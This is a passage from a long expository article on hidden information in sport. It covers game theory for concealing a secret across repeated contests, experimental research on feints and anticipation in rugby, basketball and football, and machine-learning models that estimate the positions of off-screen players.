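An opponent who knows whether the game is $a$ or $b$ can concede nothing by playing the middle column in $a$ and the left column in $b$. Full disclosure is therefore worth 0 in the long run. Ignoring the information is also worth 0, because both rows of the average table are then (2, 2, 0) and the opponent plays the right column.

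The informed player can do better by letting his information influence his choice without deciding it. Before the first round he draws a row at random. In game $a$ he draws the top row with probability 3/4, and in game $b$ with probability 1/4. He then plays that row in every round. If the opponent sees the top row, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a\mid\text{top})=\frac{\frac34\times\frac12}{\frac34\times\frac12+\frac14\times\frac12}=\frac34$$

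At those odds, the top row gives the informed player an average of 3 against the left column and 1 against each of the others. If the opponent sees the bottom row, his belief in $a$ moves to 1/4, and by symmetry that row also averages at least 1. The informed player has raised the value of the contest from 0 to 1. He gets at least this much even if his opponent draws the wrong conclusion from the row, because no column brings the average below 1.

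He must draw the row only once. If he drew again in every round with the same probabilities, the evidence would build up, and three consecutive top rows would raise the opponent's belief in $a$ to 27/28, or about 96%.

### Splitting beliefs

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all three examples. Let $p$ be the opponent's probability for game $a$, and let $u(p)$ be the *non-revealing value*, which is what the informed player can get per round if he never uses his information. It equals the value of the average table $pG_a+(1-p)G_b$. The *concavification* of $u$, written $\operatorname{cav}u$, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. On a graph, it is the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the curve. In symbols,

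$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)=\max\sum_s\lambda_s\,u(p_s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s\lambda_s\,p_s=p$$

where the weights $\lambda_s$ are positive and add up to 1. According to the theorem, the long-run value of the repeated game is exactly $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$.

| Game | $u(p)$ | $u(1/2)$ | $\operatorname{cav}u(1/2)$ | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner routine | $p(1-p)$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | Ignore the secret |
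| Safe row | $-p(1-p)$ | −1/4 | 0 | Reveal it |
| Three columns | M-shaped, with peaks of 1 at 1/4 and 3/4 | 0 | 1 | Reveal part of it |

In the corner game, the curve is already concave, so the string lies on it everywhere and the team gains nothing by revealing its secret. In the safe-row game, the curve sags, so the string runs straight between the two ends, where the opponent is certain. In the three-column game, the string bridges the dip between the peaks.

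The informed player can reach the string because he can *split* the opponent's belief. To make it become $p_s$ with probability $\lambda_s$, he can send signal $s$ with probability $\lambda_sp_s/p$ in game $a$ and $\lambda_s(1-p_s)/(1-p)$ in game $b$. The signal can be his choice of action. The only restriction is that the new beliefs must average to the old one, since an opponent who knows the policy and applies Bayes' rule can't be misled on average. After the split, the informed player stops using his information and gets $u(p_s)$ in each round.

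The proof that he can't do better relies on a limit to how much his opponent's belief can move. To earn more than $u$, the informed player must act differently in the two games, and his opponent learns from the difference. If the belief starts at 1/2, the squares of its changes add up to at most 1/4 on average, so it can jump by 0.1 or more in at most 25 rounds on average, however long the contest lasts. In nearly all other rounds the informed player barely uses his secret, so he earns about $u$ at his opponent's current belief. The average of $u$ over those beliefs can't exceed $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$.

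The opponent can hold the informed player to this value without knowing his policy. He keeps a running average of what he would have conceded if the game were $a$, and another for $b$. When either average rises above its target, he shifts towards the columns that bring it down. In the corner game both targets are 1/4. A defence that has faced mostly near-post corners would have conceded too much if the team had rehearsed the near-post routine, so it guards the near post more often.

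### Computing the policy

For larger games, finding the best split is a hard optimisation problem, because the beliefs and their weights are both unknown and $u$ has no simple formula. Gilpin and Sandholm avoided the difficulty by allowing only beliefs on an evenly spaced grid. Their program first solves the average game at each grid point, then finds the weights, the only remaining unknowns, with a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. An exact numerical answer is impossible in general, because the best probabilities in some games are irrational numbers.

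With a spacing of 0.01, the grid has 101 points for two possible games, which makes the calculation easy, but more than four trillion for ten. The method therefore suits a secret with a few possible values, such as which of two routines a team has rehearsed, but not a whole playbook. It also assumes that only one side has a secret and that the secret never changes.

### When the secret changes

If a team rehearses a different routine from time to time, what its opponents learned earlier becomes less useful. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, studied a version of the corner game in which, after each round, the secret stays the same with probability $r$ and otherwise switches to the other value. The opponent knows $r$ but never sees the switches. If $r=1$, the secret is fixed and the game is worth 1/4, as before. If $r=1/2$, the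 secret is drawn afresh each round, so the team can use it openly every time and earn 1/2. Hörner, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille had already proved that the game is worth $r/(4r-1)$ for values of $r$ from 1/2 to 2/3.

At $r=2/3$ the value is 0.4, and the best policy is simple. When the defence is at even odds, the team uses its routine openly and earns 1/2 on average. The defence now knows what the secret was, but because it may since have switched, the defence is only two-thirds sure of it at the next corner. If the secret has switched, the team again uses it openly. If it hasn't, the team uses the right routine only half the time. The team then earns 1/3 on average, whichever post the defence guards. One time in three, the ball goes where the defence expected, and the defence learns the secret again. Otherwise the defence returns to even odds. Over a long contest, the defence is at even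 odds in two rounds out of five, and the team averages $\frac25\times\frac12+\frac35\times\frac13=0.4$.

Bressaud and Quas proved that this kind of policy is optimal up to about $r=0.719$ but not at a certain $r$ just below 0.733. Renault asks what the game's value is at $r=0.9$, so even a two-by-two game becomes hard to solve once the secret can change.

*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives an algorithm for any two-state game of this kind in which rounds follow one another quickly and early payoffs count for more than late ones. The algorithm divides the opponent's possible beliefs into ranges where the informed player should reveal nothing and ranges where he should split the belief by revealing some information. While he reveals nothing, the belief drifts back towards the long-run odds. A changing secret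 usually calls for repeated revelations, unlike a fixed one.

### Saving a set piece for a big match

The long-run theory does not account for a season's last match. Suppose the team in the corner game has ten matches with one corner in each. If it uses its routine openly from the start, it earns 1/2 in total. If it tosses a coin every time, it earns 2.5. If it tosses a coin for nine matches and uses the routine in the tenth, it earns 2.75, because the defence has no later corner in which to use what it learns.

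A team has more reason to keep a routine secret when an important match is coming. Suppose that match counts $w$ times as much as an ordinary one and $m$ ordinary matches follow it. Using the routine openly in the big match gains an extra $w/4$ but loses $m/4$ afterwards. If the team is choosing only between full use and full secrecy, it should use the routine when $w$ is greater than $m$, meaning the big match counts for more than all the later ones together. A cup final at the end of a season easily meets this condition, but an important match in the first month may not.

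The theorem for very long contests is of little use for a season of this length. Renault's bound for the corner game over $T$ rounds is $1/4+1/\sqrt T$. For ten rounds this is about 0.57, which is higher than the 1/2 a team can earn in a single round, so the bound is uninformative. For 100 rounds it is 0.35. Renault also shows that the value of having the secret can only fall as the contest gets longer.

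Recent work extends the theory to other ways of scoring a contest. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) covers payoffs that depend only on long-run behaviour, so that changing any finite number of rounds makes no difference. It proves that the most the informed player can guarantee is still $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, and that he needs to reveal information only once, at the start. The opponent may be unable to hold him to that amount without knowing his policy, so some of these games have no value. The result doesn't apply to a season decided by a single match, such as a cup final, because changing that match would change the payoff. Aumann and Maschler defended long-run averages partly by arguing that players may not know when a contest will end, but teams in a league know their fixtures in advance.

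### What opponents in sport can see

The model also hides the score from the opponent, which is a serious problem for the corner illustration because a real defence sees whether a corner worked. If both sides choose at random, half of the corners go to the unguarded post, and the defence learns from the result of the first of these which routine the team has rehearsed. By then the team has earned only 1/2 on average, no more than it would have earned by using the routine openly at the first corner. Renault gives a version of the theorem for any pattern of signals, and in that version the corner game with visible results has a long-run value of 0, so choosing at random no longer protects the secret. A real team could also take ordinary corners that test neither routine until the match that matters, but the tables leave out this option.

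Opponents can also see less than they do in the model. A defence that saw none of the earlier corners would concede 1/2 every time, however often the team used its routine. Match video makes this unlikely in professional sport, though an analyst may still not recognise a routine that broke down early.

In the proof, the opponent only has to respond to what is known so far and does not plan ahead. A team usually faces a different opponent each week, but a series of opponents could do the same if they all study the same video. Both teams usually have secrets, and this matters more than the change of opponents. Renault notes that an infinitely repeated game may have no value in that case.

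The called play in American football is a different kind of secret, because the offence chooses a new one for each down. Using it reveals little about the next call unless the calls form a pattern, so the offence has to decide when to reveal it during the few seconds of the play. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games*, point out that in continuous movement, unlike in the standard repeated game, a player may need to manipulate the opponent's beliefs at several moments. In one of their test problems, a player races an opponent to a target that only the player knows. The player's best plan is to head for the average position of the possible targets until a critical time, then reveal the real one by turning towards it. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, made the calculation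 fast enough to revise such a plan about ten times a second.

The 2025 paper also simulates a football play with eleven players on each side. The offence has privately chosen either a run up the middle or a throw, and in the computed solution it hides the choice for 0.5 seconds. The delay helps because a defender who has already started towards the wrong place needs time to stop and turn. Ghimire and colleagues call the delay comparable to the figure of about one second in coaching analyses. The agreement is loose, since the coaching figure is about twice the simulated one. The simulation also simplifies the throw by rewarding the offence for getting any player far downfield.

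## How people read opponents and how feints mislead them

Human attackers also exploit the time a defender needs to stop and turn. They use *feints*, movements that suggest one action just before the player does another. Feints work because defenders try to predict the attacker's next move, and experienced defenders often predict it well.

### Guessing where the ball will go

Defenders can predict what an opponent will do from the positions of the other players, the opponent's early body movements, and what they know of his habits. In *What will Happen Next?*, Felsen, Agrawal and Malik (2017) showed people still images from college water polo matches, each from just before a player passed, shot or lost the ball, and asked them to mark the head of the player who would have it next. Four people who had played competitively for at least four years were right 73% of the time. Nine people who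 had never seen or played the game first studied a set of examples with the answers, and were right 55% of the time.

Simple rules based on position did much worse. Choosing the nearest teammate was right 28% of the time, and choosing the teammate farthest from any defender was right 37%. A computer model that combined the positions of each player, his nearest opponent and the player with the ball reached 45.5%. It tended to pick an unmarked player on the edge of the attack, even when he was not facing the passer. The people could see which way each player was facing, which probably explains part of their advantage. They also knew the ball was about to leave the passer's hand, whereas a defender in a match has to judge that for himself.

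In one test, 18 people who knew basketball watched five-second clips made from tracking data, with the end blanked out. They had to pick which of 16 events, such as a pass, a dribble or a free throw, came at the end of each clip. They were right 13.5% of the time when the last two seconds were missing, 20.6% when one second was missing and 24.4% when 0.4 seconds were missing. Random guessing would score about 6%. Each figure rests on only 90 answers, so the difference between 20.6% and 24.4% could easily be chance. The scores also don't show that basketball is harder to read than water polo, because this test had more possible answers and the tracking data didn't include the players' posture.

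Neither test let people use what they knew about a particular opponent. In a match, skilled players also consider what an opponent prefers to do at a given score or from a given part of the court, according to a review by Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh (2024), *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport*.

### Cutting the clip before the turn

The basketball test is a version of the *occlusion experiment*, the standard way to study anticipation in sport. The researcher records an action, cuts the recording partway through and asks the viewer to predict the rest. Repeating this with earlier and later cuts shows when useful information appears. If the choice is between left and right, a viewer who is guessing will score about 50%. A score far below 50% means that the viewer has picked up a false cue.

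Jackson, Warren and Abernethy used this method in *Anticipation skill and susceptibility to deceptive movement* (2006) to study the rugby side-step, in which a runner seems to turn one way and then goes the other. They showed videos of approaching runners to 14 skilled players and 14 novices. Side-steps misled the novices but not the skilled players. Both groups were more confident about the clips that contained a side-step, so a confident viewer could still be misled. In a later replication that Raffan and colleagues describe, side-steps misled skilled players too, though less than novices.

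In *Detecting Deception in Movement*, Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012) recorded rugby attackers trying to get past defenders and selected eight side-steps that had drawn the defender at least 5 cm the wrong way. They used these and four runs without a feint to animate an attacker in virtual reality. Fourteen professional rugby players and 14 people who had never played rugby judged which way he would go. The animation stopped either when his foot landed just before his first change of direction or 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds later.

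At the 100-millisecond cut, the professionals correctly judged about 82% of the side-steps and the novices about 24%. The novices kept trusting the attacker's first movement, even though it was misleading in the two thirds of runs that were side-steps. A novice who always predicted the opposite of that movement would have been right in two thirds of all the runs.

A side-stepping attacker exaggerates the movements of his head, shoulders and outside foot, which do not determine where he finally runs. He moves his centre of mass as little as possible, because a large sideways shift would make it hard to turn back. Brault and colleagues call the centre of mass an "honest" signal and the exaggerated movements "deceptive" ones. For each signal they calculated

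$$\tau = \frac{x}{\dot x}$$

where $x$ is the distance or angle left before that part of the body turns back and $\dot x$ is the speed at which it is closing that gap. Tau is therefore the time left before the turn if the speed stays the same. The professionals' accuracy followed the tau of the centre of mass most closely, while the novices' followed the tau of the shoulders. Brault and colleagues estimated that the professionals could use the centre of mass to judge most runs correctly from about 183 milliseconds before the turn, and the novices only from about 17 milliseconds before it.

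Twelve professionals and twelve novices then moved to intercept the attacker. The professionals waited 268 milliseconds on average before moving, and the novices 193. The professionals started the wrong way on 14% of side-steps, compared with 42% for the novices, and finished about 20 cm closer to the attacker.

### Being fooled and finding out

Warren-West and Jackson (2020), in *Seeing the Bigger Picture*, objected that these cuts came too late to show what fools a defender. Accuracy was already rising from one cut to the next, so the analysis identified cues that help people discover a feint rather than the cues that first mislead them. Warren-West and Jackson started earlier, used eight cuts, and tested 15 serious and 15 recreational players.

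They also separated two reasons for a wrong answer. One viewer may be unable to tell a feint from a real turn, while another may simply be too ready to believe what he sees. Let $H$ be the share of real turns that a viewer judges correctly and $F$ the share of feints that he takes for real turns. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The number $d'$ measures how well he tells the two apart, and $c$ measures his bias, with negative values meaning that he tends to believe the first movement. A viewer who believes 90% of real turns and 70% of feints has a $d'$ of 0.76 and a $c$ of −0.90.

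While the side-step was taking effect, the serious players had a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.98 and the recreational players 0.60. As the clips grew longer, both groups became more inclined to believe the first movement, by similar amounts. Warren-West and Jackson had told them that half the runs were feints and that runners would go left and right equally often. The direction of the first movement was therefore no evidence of the runner's final direction, but the players still followed it. Once the real direction began to show, the serious players recovered sooner.

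A follow-up with 38 high-skilled and recreational players only partly confirmed this. *Earlier Detection Facilitates Skilled Responses to Deceptive Actions* (Warren-Westgate, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) describes how players watched projections of life-size runners, moved as if to make a tackle, and then said which way the runner was going. Their spoken answers showed that the feints at first fooled both groups about equally. By the fifth of seven cut-off points, the high-skilled players had recovered to about 50% correct on feints, while the recreational players were at their lowest. The high-skilled players' movements were more accurate even at the early cut-off points, with 55.5% in the right direction against 47.4%. Both groups moved about equally often, so the high-skilled players' advantage did not come simply from standing still for longer, which Brault and colleagues' results might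 have suggested. The evidence that skilled players detect feints earlier is therefore stronger than the evidence that feints fool them less at first.

Warren-Westgate and colleagues found that high-skilled players looked at the runner's head 15% of the time, compared with 30% for recreational players, and looked more at the abdomen. In *Shot deception in basketball* (2022), players looked more at the shooter's hips and legs when they judged a shot or fake correctly, and more at the ball and head when they judged wrongly. It may be hard to coach players directly on where to look. Raffan and colleagues report that basketball defenders kept looking at the head or the ball, and kept falling for fakes, even after expert coaches had told them to watch the torso.

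### False cues and withheld cues

A player can also hide his plan without suggesting a false one. A volleyball player may delay any sign of whether she will smash the ball or tap it softly over the net. Jackson and colleagues called this "disguise" and reserved "deception" for false cues. Raffan and colleagues use "deception" for both and call the use of false cues "deceit". In a left-or-right occlusion test, a perfect disguise keeps viewers' accuracy at 50%, while a successful feint lowers it below 50%.

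Players can disguise their intentions even during the action itself. Opponents found the tennis player Pete Sampras's serve very hard to read, reportedly because his childhood coach called out the direction only late in the swing. In experiments that Raffan and colleagues review, skilled tennis players lost some of their advantage over weaker ones when an opponent disguised a stroke until late, but kept it when the disguise ended early. Skilled viewers of soccer penalties also lost some of their advantage when the kicker wore a shirt with circles or zigzags. In American football, a whole defence can disguise its coverage by lining up the same way for different plans.

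A feint helps the attacker only if the defender trusts the false cue too much or has to act before he can see the attacker's true direction. A defender who knows how often his opponent fakes can discount the cue. The attacker must give the false cue early enough for the defender to start responding, but late enough that he cannot correct his response in time.

Experiments on the basketball head fake show how much timing matters. The passer turns his head one way and throws the other, which makes defenders respond more slowly and make more mistakes. Polzien, Güldenpenning and Weigelt (2021), in *A question of (perfect) timing*, varied the delay between the head turn and the pass from 0 to 800 milliseconds and found that the fake worked best at 300. With no delay, the defender sees the true cue at the same time as the false one, and after a long delay the defender has probably had time to recover.

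Eyes can mislead in the same way. Raffan and colleagues describe an experiment in which soccer players tried to intercept real passes while the kicker looked towards the target half the time and away from it the other half. The kicker's gaze therefore didn't predict where the pass would go, yet both skilled and less skilled players did worse when the kicker looked away from the target, and the less skilled players suffered more. Malcolm Butler read the quarterback's eyes before his Super Bowl interception, but a quarterback who expects defenders to do this can deliberately look away from his target.

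### What a feint costs the player who makes it

A head fake is harder to perform than an ordinary pass because the head and arms have to move in opposite directions. In *Practice reduces the costs of producing head fakes in basketball*, Böer, Weigelt and colleagues (2023) had 24 novices make 320 passes a day for five days, with and without head fakes. A picture of a defender told them which pass to make, and a tone told them when to start. On the first day, when the picture and tone came together, passes with a fake started 57 milliseconds later than ordinary passes, and the error rate was 12.8 percentage points higher. By the fifth day, these differences had fallen to 23 milliseconds and 3.2 points, although the drop in the delay was not statistically significant. When the novices had 400 milliseconds to prepare, the differences were gone after one day of practice.

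Defenders can also detect a fake from its late start. Böer and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunde and colleagues in which pairs of people took turns throwing, or pretending to throw, a small ball at a basket beside their opponent. Fakes started later than real throws, and a delay of 100 milliseconds made the defender over 10% more likely to judge the throw a fake. Similar leaked cues lower a penalty taker's scoring rate. A player can avoid most of the delay by deciding on the fake while still approaching the defender. Böer and colleagues tested only novices, so professionals may not have the delay at all.

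Using a feint too often also weakens it. Rare head fakes slow defenders more than frequent ones, according to *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball*.

### Linebackers and the faked run

In American football, a *play-action pass* is a play in which the quarterback pretends to hand the ball to a runner, then keeps it and throws. Like the run-pass option that caught Curtis Lofton, the play is meant to draw linebackers forward and open space behind them. But in a play-action pass, the quarterback already knows he will throw.

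In *Investigating trade-offs made by American football linebackers using tracking data*, Eager and Seth (2023) measured how far linebackers and safeties near the line had moved two seconds into such plays during the 2017 to 2021 NFL seasons. They used a statistical model to estimate how far a typical player would have moved from the same starting position in the same situation, then compared each player's actual movement with that estimate. For real runs, they made a similar comparison using how much closer each player had come to the runner.

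Linebackers who moved less than expected towards faked runs also tended to move less than expected towards real ones, with a correlation of −0.40 between resisting fakes and closing in on real runs. This suggests that linebackers differ more in how readily they believe a run is coming, which is the bias that $c$ measures in the rugby experiments, than in how well they tell fakes from real runs. If they differed mainly in telling them apart, the same players would do well on both measures. Denzel Perryman did do well on both, moving about 0.7 yards less than expected towards fakes and 0.65 yards more than expected towards real runs, so the trade-off doesn't hold for every player.

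These tendencies are fairly stable. A player's score for resisting fakes in one season correlated at 0.57 with his score in the next. But the score was almost unrelated to how often he broke up passes on these plays or to the grades analysts gave his coverage. Those measures are erratic, so the study doesn't establish how much a team gains from a linebacker who stays back.

Some offences also drew larger reactions to their fakes than others. In 2021, the defender who stepped forward most on each fake by the Tennessee Titans came an average of 1.24 yards farther than expected, compared with 0.44 yards against Washington. The Titans had one of the league's best runners, Derrick Henry, so defenders had good reason to expect a real handoff. Detroit and Houston also drew large movements despite their poor passing offences, and Eager and Seth suggest that defences could concentrate on the run against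 them because their passing was less of a threat. Stepping towards a faked run may therefore be a reasonable decision even when it turns out to be wrong. Defences can also adjust. In 2017 and 2018, linebackers moved towards the San Francisco 49ers' real runs more than they did against most teams, but in 2019 and 2020 they moved less than against most teams, perhaps because they had learned to expect fakes.

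### Dribblers and defenders in soccer

A soccer defender facing a dribbler can often avoid committing himself by moving with him. Yamazaki, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *A behavioral principle underlying attacker-defender interactions in soccer*, studied 18,088 one-on-one encounters from 306 matches in Japan's top league. They modelled each player's acceleration as

$$\dot{\mathbf v} = -\frac{\mathbf v}{T} + f\left(\cos\theta\,\mathbf e_1 + \sin\theta\,\mathbf e_2\right)$$

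Here $\mathbf v$ is his velocity, $T$ is the time he takes to slow down when he makes no effort, and $f$ is the strength of his push. The direction $\mathbf e_1$ points at his opponent, $\mathbf e_2$ points sideways, and $\theta$ is the angle between his push and $\mathbf e_1$.

Attackers most often pushed at about 90° to that line, almost straight sideways. Defenders most often pushed at about 65°, mainly sideways but slightly towards the attacker. In about 85% of encounters, both pushed to the same side. Yamazaki and colleagues propose that the defender tries to make his future speed relative to the attacker as small as possible, and that the attacker chooses his direction to prevent this. In the model, the defender succeeds when the two sideways pushes match:

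$$f_a\sin\theta_a = f_d\sin\theta_d$$

A defender with the stronger push can match any angle the attacker chooses. If the attacker's push is 25% stronger, the defender cannot match angles between about 53° and 127°. The most common angles shifted with the players' relative strength roughly as the model predicts, but by less.

The data cannot show whether defenders are aiming to match speed, since trying to minimise their future distance from the attacker leads to the same formula. The model also holds each player's angle fixed throughout an encounter, so it cannot represent a feint, in which the attacker changes direction partway through. It is consistent with the coaching advice to "jockey", which means backing off and moving alongside the attacker instead of lunging for the ball. A defender who jockeys relies less on predicting the attacker's next turn.

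### From clips to matches

Laboratory studies mostly agree that feints and disguise make it harder to anticipate an opponent's actions. *How to Trick Your Opponent*, a 2017 review, found this effect in 17 of the 21 studies that tested for it, and found that experts generally did better than novices. In a French boxing experiment reported in *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition*, however, experts responded to 47% of feints, compared with 30% for intermediates and 23% for beginners. A boxer who ignores a real punch gets hit, so it may be better to respond when in doubt, and the higher figure may not mean that experts were worse at recognising feints.

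Handball goalkeepers show the opposite bias. Warren-West and Jackson, discussing earlier work, note that goalkeepers and outfield players were equally good at telling real penalty throws from fakes, but goalkeepers were more inclined to expect a fake. A goalkeeper who responds to a fake may not have time to stop the real throw. A clip test that counts only correct answers doesn't measure how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

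Match records also show that professionals remain vulnerable to feints. *Shot fakes as an indicator of successful offense in basketball* reports that 73% of shot fakes gave the attacker an advantage. This is compatible with the laboratory evidence of expert skill, because attackers choose when to fake, presumably when a defender looks ready to jump. A defender who has jumped cannot change direction until he lands.

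Most experiments compare groups, so they show that skilled players read clips better on average, but not that a player who scores well on clips will defend better than an equally experienced teammate who scores badly. Warren-Westgate and colleagues also got different results depending on whether they measured what players said or how they moved. Raffan and colleagues point out that most studies test a lone viewer who cannot influence the opponent. On the field, an attacker watches how the defender reacts and can abandon a failed feint, and other defenders may be close enough to cover for a teammate who is fooled.

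## Estimating players who are out of view

In the feint experiments, viewers could see their opponent until the clip stopped. In a match, opponents often move out of view of players, broadcast cameras, or the programs that control robot players. Inferring a plan from positions then requires estimating the missing ones. Statisticians call this filling in of missing values *imputation*.

The main camera in a soccer broadcast follows the ball, so on average only 9 to 12 of the 22 players are on screen, according to *FOOTPASS* (2025), a dataset of annotated broadcasts. Event data, which locates only the player on the ball, leaves out about 95% of player positions. In the two-dimensional simulation league of RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, each simulated player receives noisy reports of what is in its own field of view.

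### How the Graph Imputer works

The best-known model for filling these gaps is the Graph Imputer, which Omidshafiei, Hennes and colleagues developed at the AI company DeepMind and described in *Multiagent off-screen behavior prediction in football* (2022). Newer models are more accurate, but researchers still compare their work with it.

The model's input is the coordinates of the 22 players and the ball, recorded about six times a second, with a *mask* that marks each position as known or missing. The model replaces each missing position with its own estimate, so it always has a complete scene. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, condenses each player's path so far into a list of numbers.

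The model then combines information about different players in a *graph network*. Each player is a node, and so is the ball. If $v_i$ is the list of numbers for node $i$, the network computes a message for every pair of nodes, adds up the messages that reach each node, and uses the total to update it:

$$e_{ij}=f_e(v_i,v_j),\qquad v_j'=f_v\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}e_{ij}\Big)$$

The functions $f_e$ and $f_v$ are small neural networks. They are the same for every pair, so the order of the players in the data makes no difference. If three visible defenders step forward together, their messages can move the estimate for a fourth defender who is off screen.

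An unseen player may have run forward or stayed back, and an average of the two could put him somewhere he would never go. The model therefore draws a *latent variable* for each player, a list of 16 random numbers whose distribution depends on the information from the graph network. Another graph network turns these numbers into a probability distribution over the player's next movement. He might run forward in one draw and stay back in another, so many draws give a distribution over his position.

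During training, an additional network also receives the true positions and uses them to choose values for the latent variable. The training penalises differences between those values and the ones the model would draw without the true positions, so the model learns to draw useful values when those positions are missing.

The model also runs the whole process backwards from later frames and combines the two estimates. If the player was last visible $\tau_p$ steps ago and will reappear in $\tau_f$ steps, one way to combine them is

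$$\hat x=\frac{\tau_f\,\hat x_{\text{forward}}+\tau_p\,\hat x_{\text{backward}}}{\tau_f+\tau_p}$$

For a player who left the picture two steps ago and returns in eight, the forward estimate gets 80% of the weight.

### What later frames contribute

To measure the model's errors, Omidshafiei and colleagues needed matches in which they knew where everyone was. They took full tracking data from 105 Premier League matches, cut it into clips of 9.6 seconds, and hid every player outside the view of a simulated camera that followed the ball. On average, 12.8 players were in view. The paper gives no unit for the errors, so they are useful only for comparing models:

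| Model | Past frames only | Past and later frames |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, each player separately | 1.579 | 0.350 |
| Recurrent network that pools nearby players | 1.049 | 0.198 |
| Earlier graph network | 0.865 | – |
| Cubic curve between exit and return | – | 0.193 |
| Graph Imputer | – | 0.153 |

The cubic curve uses no knowledge of soccer and only joins the place where a player went out of view to the place where he reappeared. It still did better than every model that used only the past, so knowing where a player reappears helped the estimates more than any of the modelling did.

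Engineers call estimating from past observations alone *filtering*, and estimating from both past and later observations *smoothing*. An analyst studying a recording can do either, but a player during a match can only filter. The Graph Imputer smooths, so its error of 0.153 is weak evidence of how well a defender could keep track of a winger behind him. The test was also fairly easy because every player was visible at the start and end of each clip, and the test clips came from the same group of matches as the training clips.

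### Real broadcasts and event records

In real broadcasts, players can stay out of view for much longer than ten seconds. In *Event2Tracking* (2025), Hughes, Horton and colleagues used windows of up to a minute from real broadcast tracking and checked the results against data from cameras installed in the stadiums. They trained their model on 700 matches and tested it on 52. The model uses *attention*, a method in which a network learns how much each item should influence every other. It applies attention along each player's path, then across all players at the same instant, and then between each path and the list of passes, shots and other events.

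With one-minute windows, the new model's average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between estimated and true positions, was 3.22 metres for players. The error was 4.60 metres for a version of the Graph Imputer without random draws, and 6.72 metres for straight lines between sightings. Lengthening the window from ten seconds to a minute reduced the new model's error from 4.13 metres to 3.22, but hardly changed the Graph Imputer's. A similar attention model without event data had an error of 3.62 metres, so the event data helped somewhat with players. It helped more with the ball, reducing the error from 5.46 metres to 3.51. These averages include the time when a player was on screen, so the error for unseen players is probably larger.

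*Inferring Player Location in Sports Matches* (Everett, Beal and colleagues, 2023) used event data alone to estimate where all 22 players were at each event in 34 South Korean league matches. The model used each player's role, the current event, and the time and place of his previous and next on-ball events. Its average error was 6.88 metres, compared with 18.01 metres for a straight line between a player's own events. Removing the graph network raised the error only to 7.09 metres, so most of the accuracy came from the other parts of the model. Goalkeepers were the easiest to locate, and defenders were easier than attackers.

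The model estimated players' positions separately for each event, so a player's estimated position sometimes moved impossibly far between two events less than a second apart. It initially overestimated the distance players ran by 11.5%. It also requires the location of a player's next touch of the ball, so it cannot run during a match.

### An uncertainty for each position

A single estimated position doesn't show how wrong it might be. In *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling*, Capellera, Rubio and colleagues (2026) draw an ellipse around each estimate that should contain the true position 95% of the time. They use a *diffusion model*. In training, they add random noise to real positions in 50 steps, until only noise remains, and teach a network to predict the added noise. To fill a gap, the model starts from random positions and removes the predicted noise in stages,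 guided by the known positions. Each random start produces a different version of the whole scene.

The network also estimates how uncertain its noise prediction is for each position. If $V$ is the uncertainty about a position before one stage and $V'$ the uncertainty after it, then

$$V'\approx(aI+bJ)\,V\,(aI+bJ)^{\top}+b^2\,\Sigma$$

$V$ and $\Sigma$ are two-by-two matrices that each describe an ellipse, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on how much noise the stage removes, and $J$ measures how the predicted noise would change if the position moved slightly. The expression containing $V$ carries forward the uncertainty from earlier stages, and $b^2\Sigma$ adds the uncertainty from the current one.

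Capellera and colleagues tested the model on short clips in which they hid some players' paths entirely, or hid only the middle or end. The 95% ellipses contained the true position 97.0% of the time in soccer, 95.1% in American football and 87.9% in basketball, where the miss rate was more than twice the intended 5%. When the model forecast professional basketball players' movements from the past alone, the ellipses contained the true position 81.1% of the time.

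The model's position error in American football was 2.38 yards, compared with 3.55 for the best earlier model. But both figures are for the best of 20 generated versions, and a user who doesn't know the players' true positions can't tell which version that is. Capellera and colleagues therefore trained another network to rank the versions by likely error. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking in soccer and 0.55 in basketball.

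### Estimating from the past alone

A simple way to filter is to assume that an unseen player has kept his place in the team's formation. Choi (2026), in *Training-Free Off-Screen Player Imputation for Broadcast-Based Spatial Football Analytics*, turned this into a method that needs no training data. For each player, the program keeps a running average of his *offset*, his position relative to the centre of his team. It subtracts each visible player's offset from his current position, which gives a separate estimate of the team's centre, and then averages these estimates:

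$$\hat c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{visible}}(p_i-o_i),\qquad \hat p_j=\hat c+o_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of visible teammates, $p_i$ is a player's position, $o_i$ is his offset and $j$ is the unseen player.

Suppose three visible players stand 60, 68 and 75 metres from their own goal line, and usually play 2, 8 and 18 metres ahead of the team's centre. Subtracting these usual distances gives estimates of 58, 60 and 57 metres for the centre, or about 58 on average. An unseen defender who usually plays 20 metres behind the centre should then be at about 38 metres. Averaging the visible players' positions would put the centre too far forward, at about 68 metres, because the camera is showing the forward part of the team.

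Choi tested the method on the first halves of three fully tracked matches, with a simulated camera showing a 44-metre stretch of the pitch. The median error for unseen players was 9.7 to 11.6 metres, depending on the match. Moving each player gradually from his last known position towards the visible players gave errors of 17.9 to 19.6 metres, and assuming a fixed formation gave 20.7 to 22.7. Choi's method therefore relies mostly on the inference that an unseen player has probably moved with his team. A defender could reason the same way about a winger behind him, but would be wrong if the winger had left his usual place.

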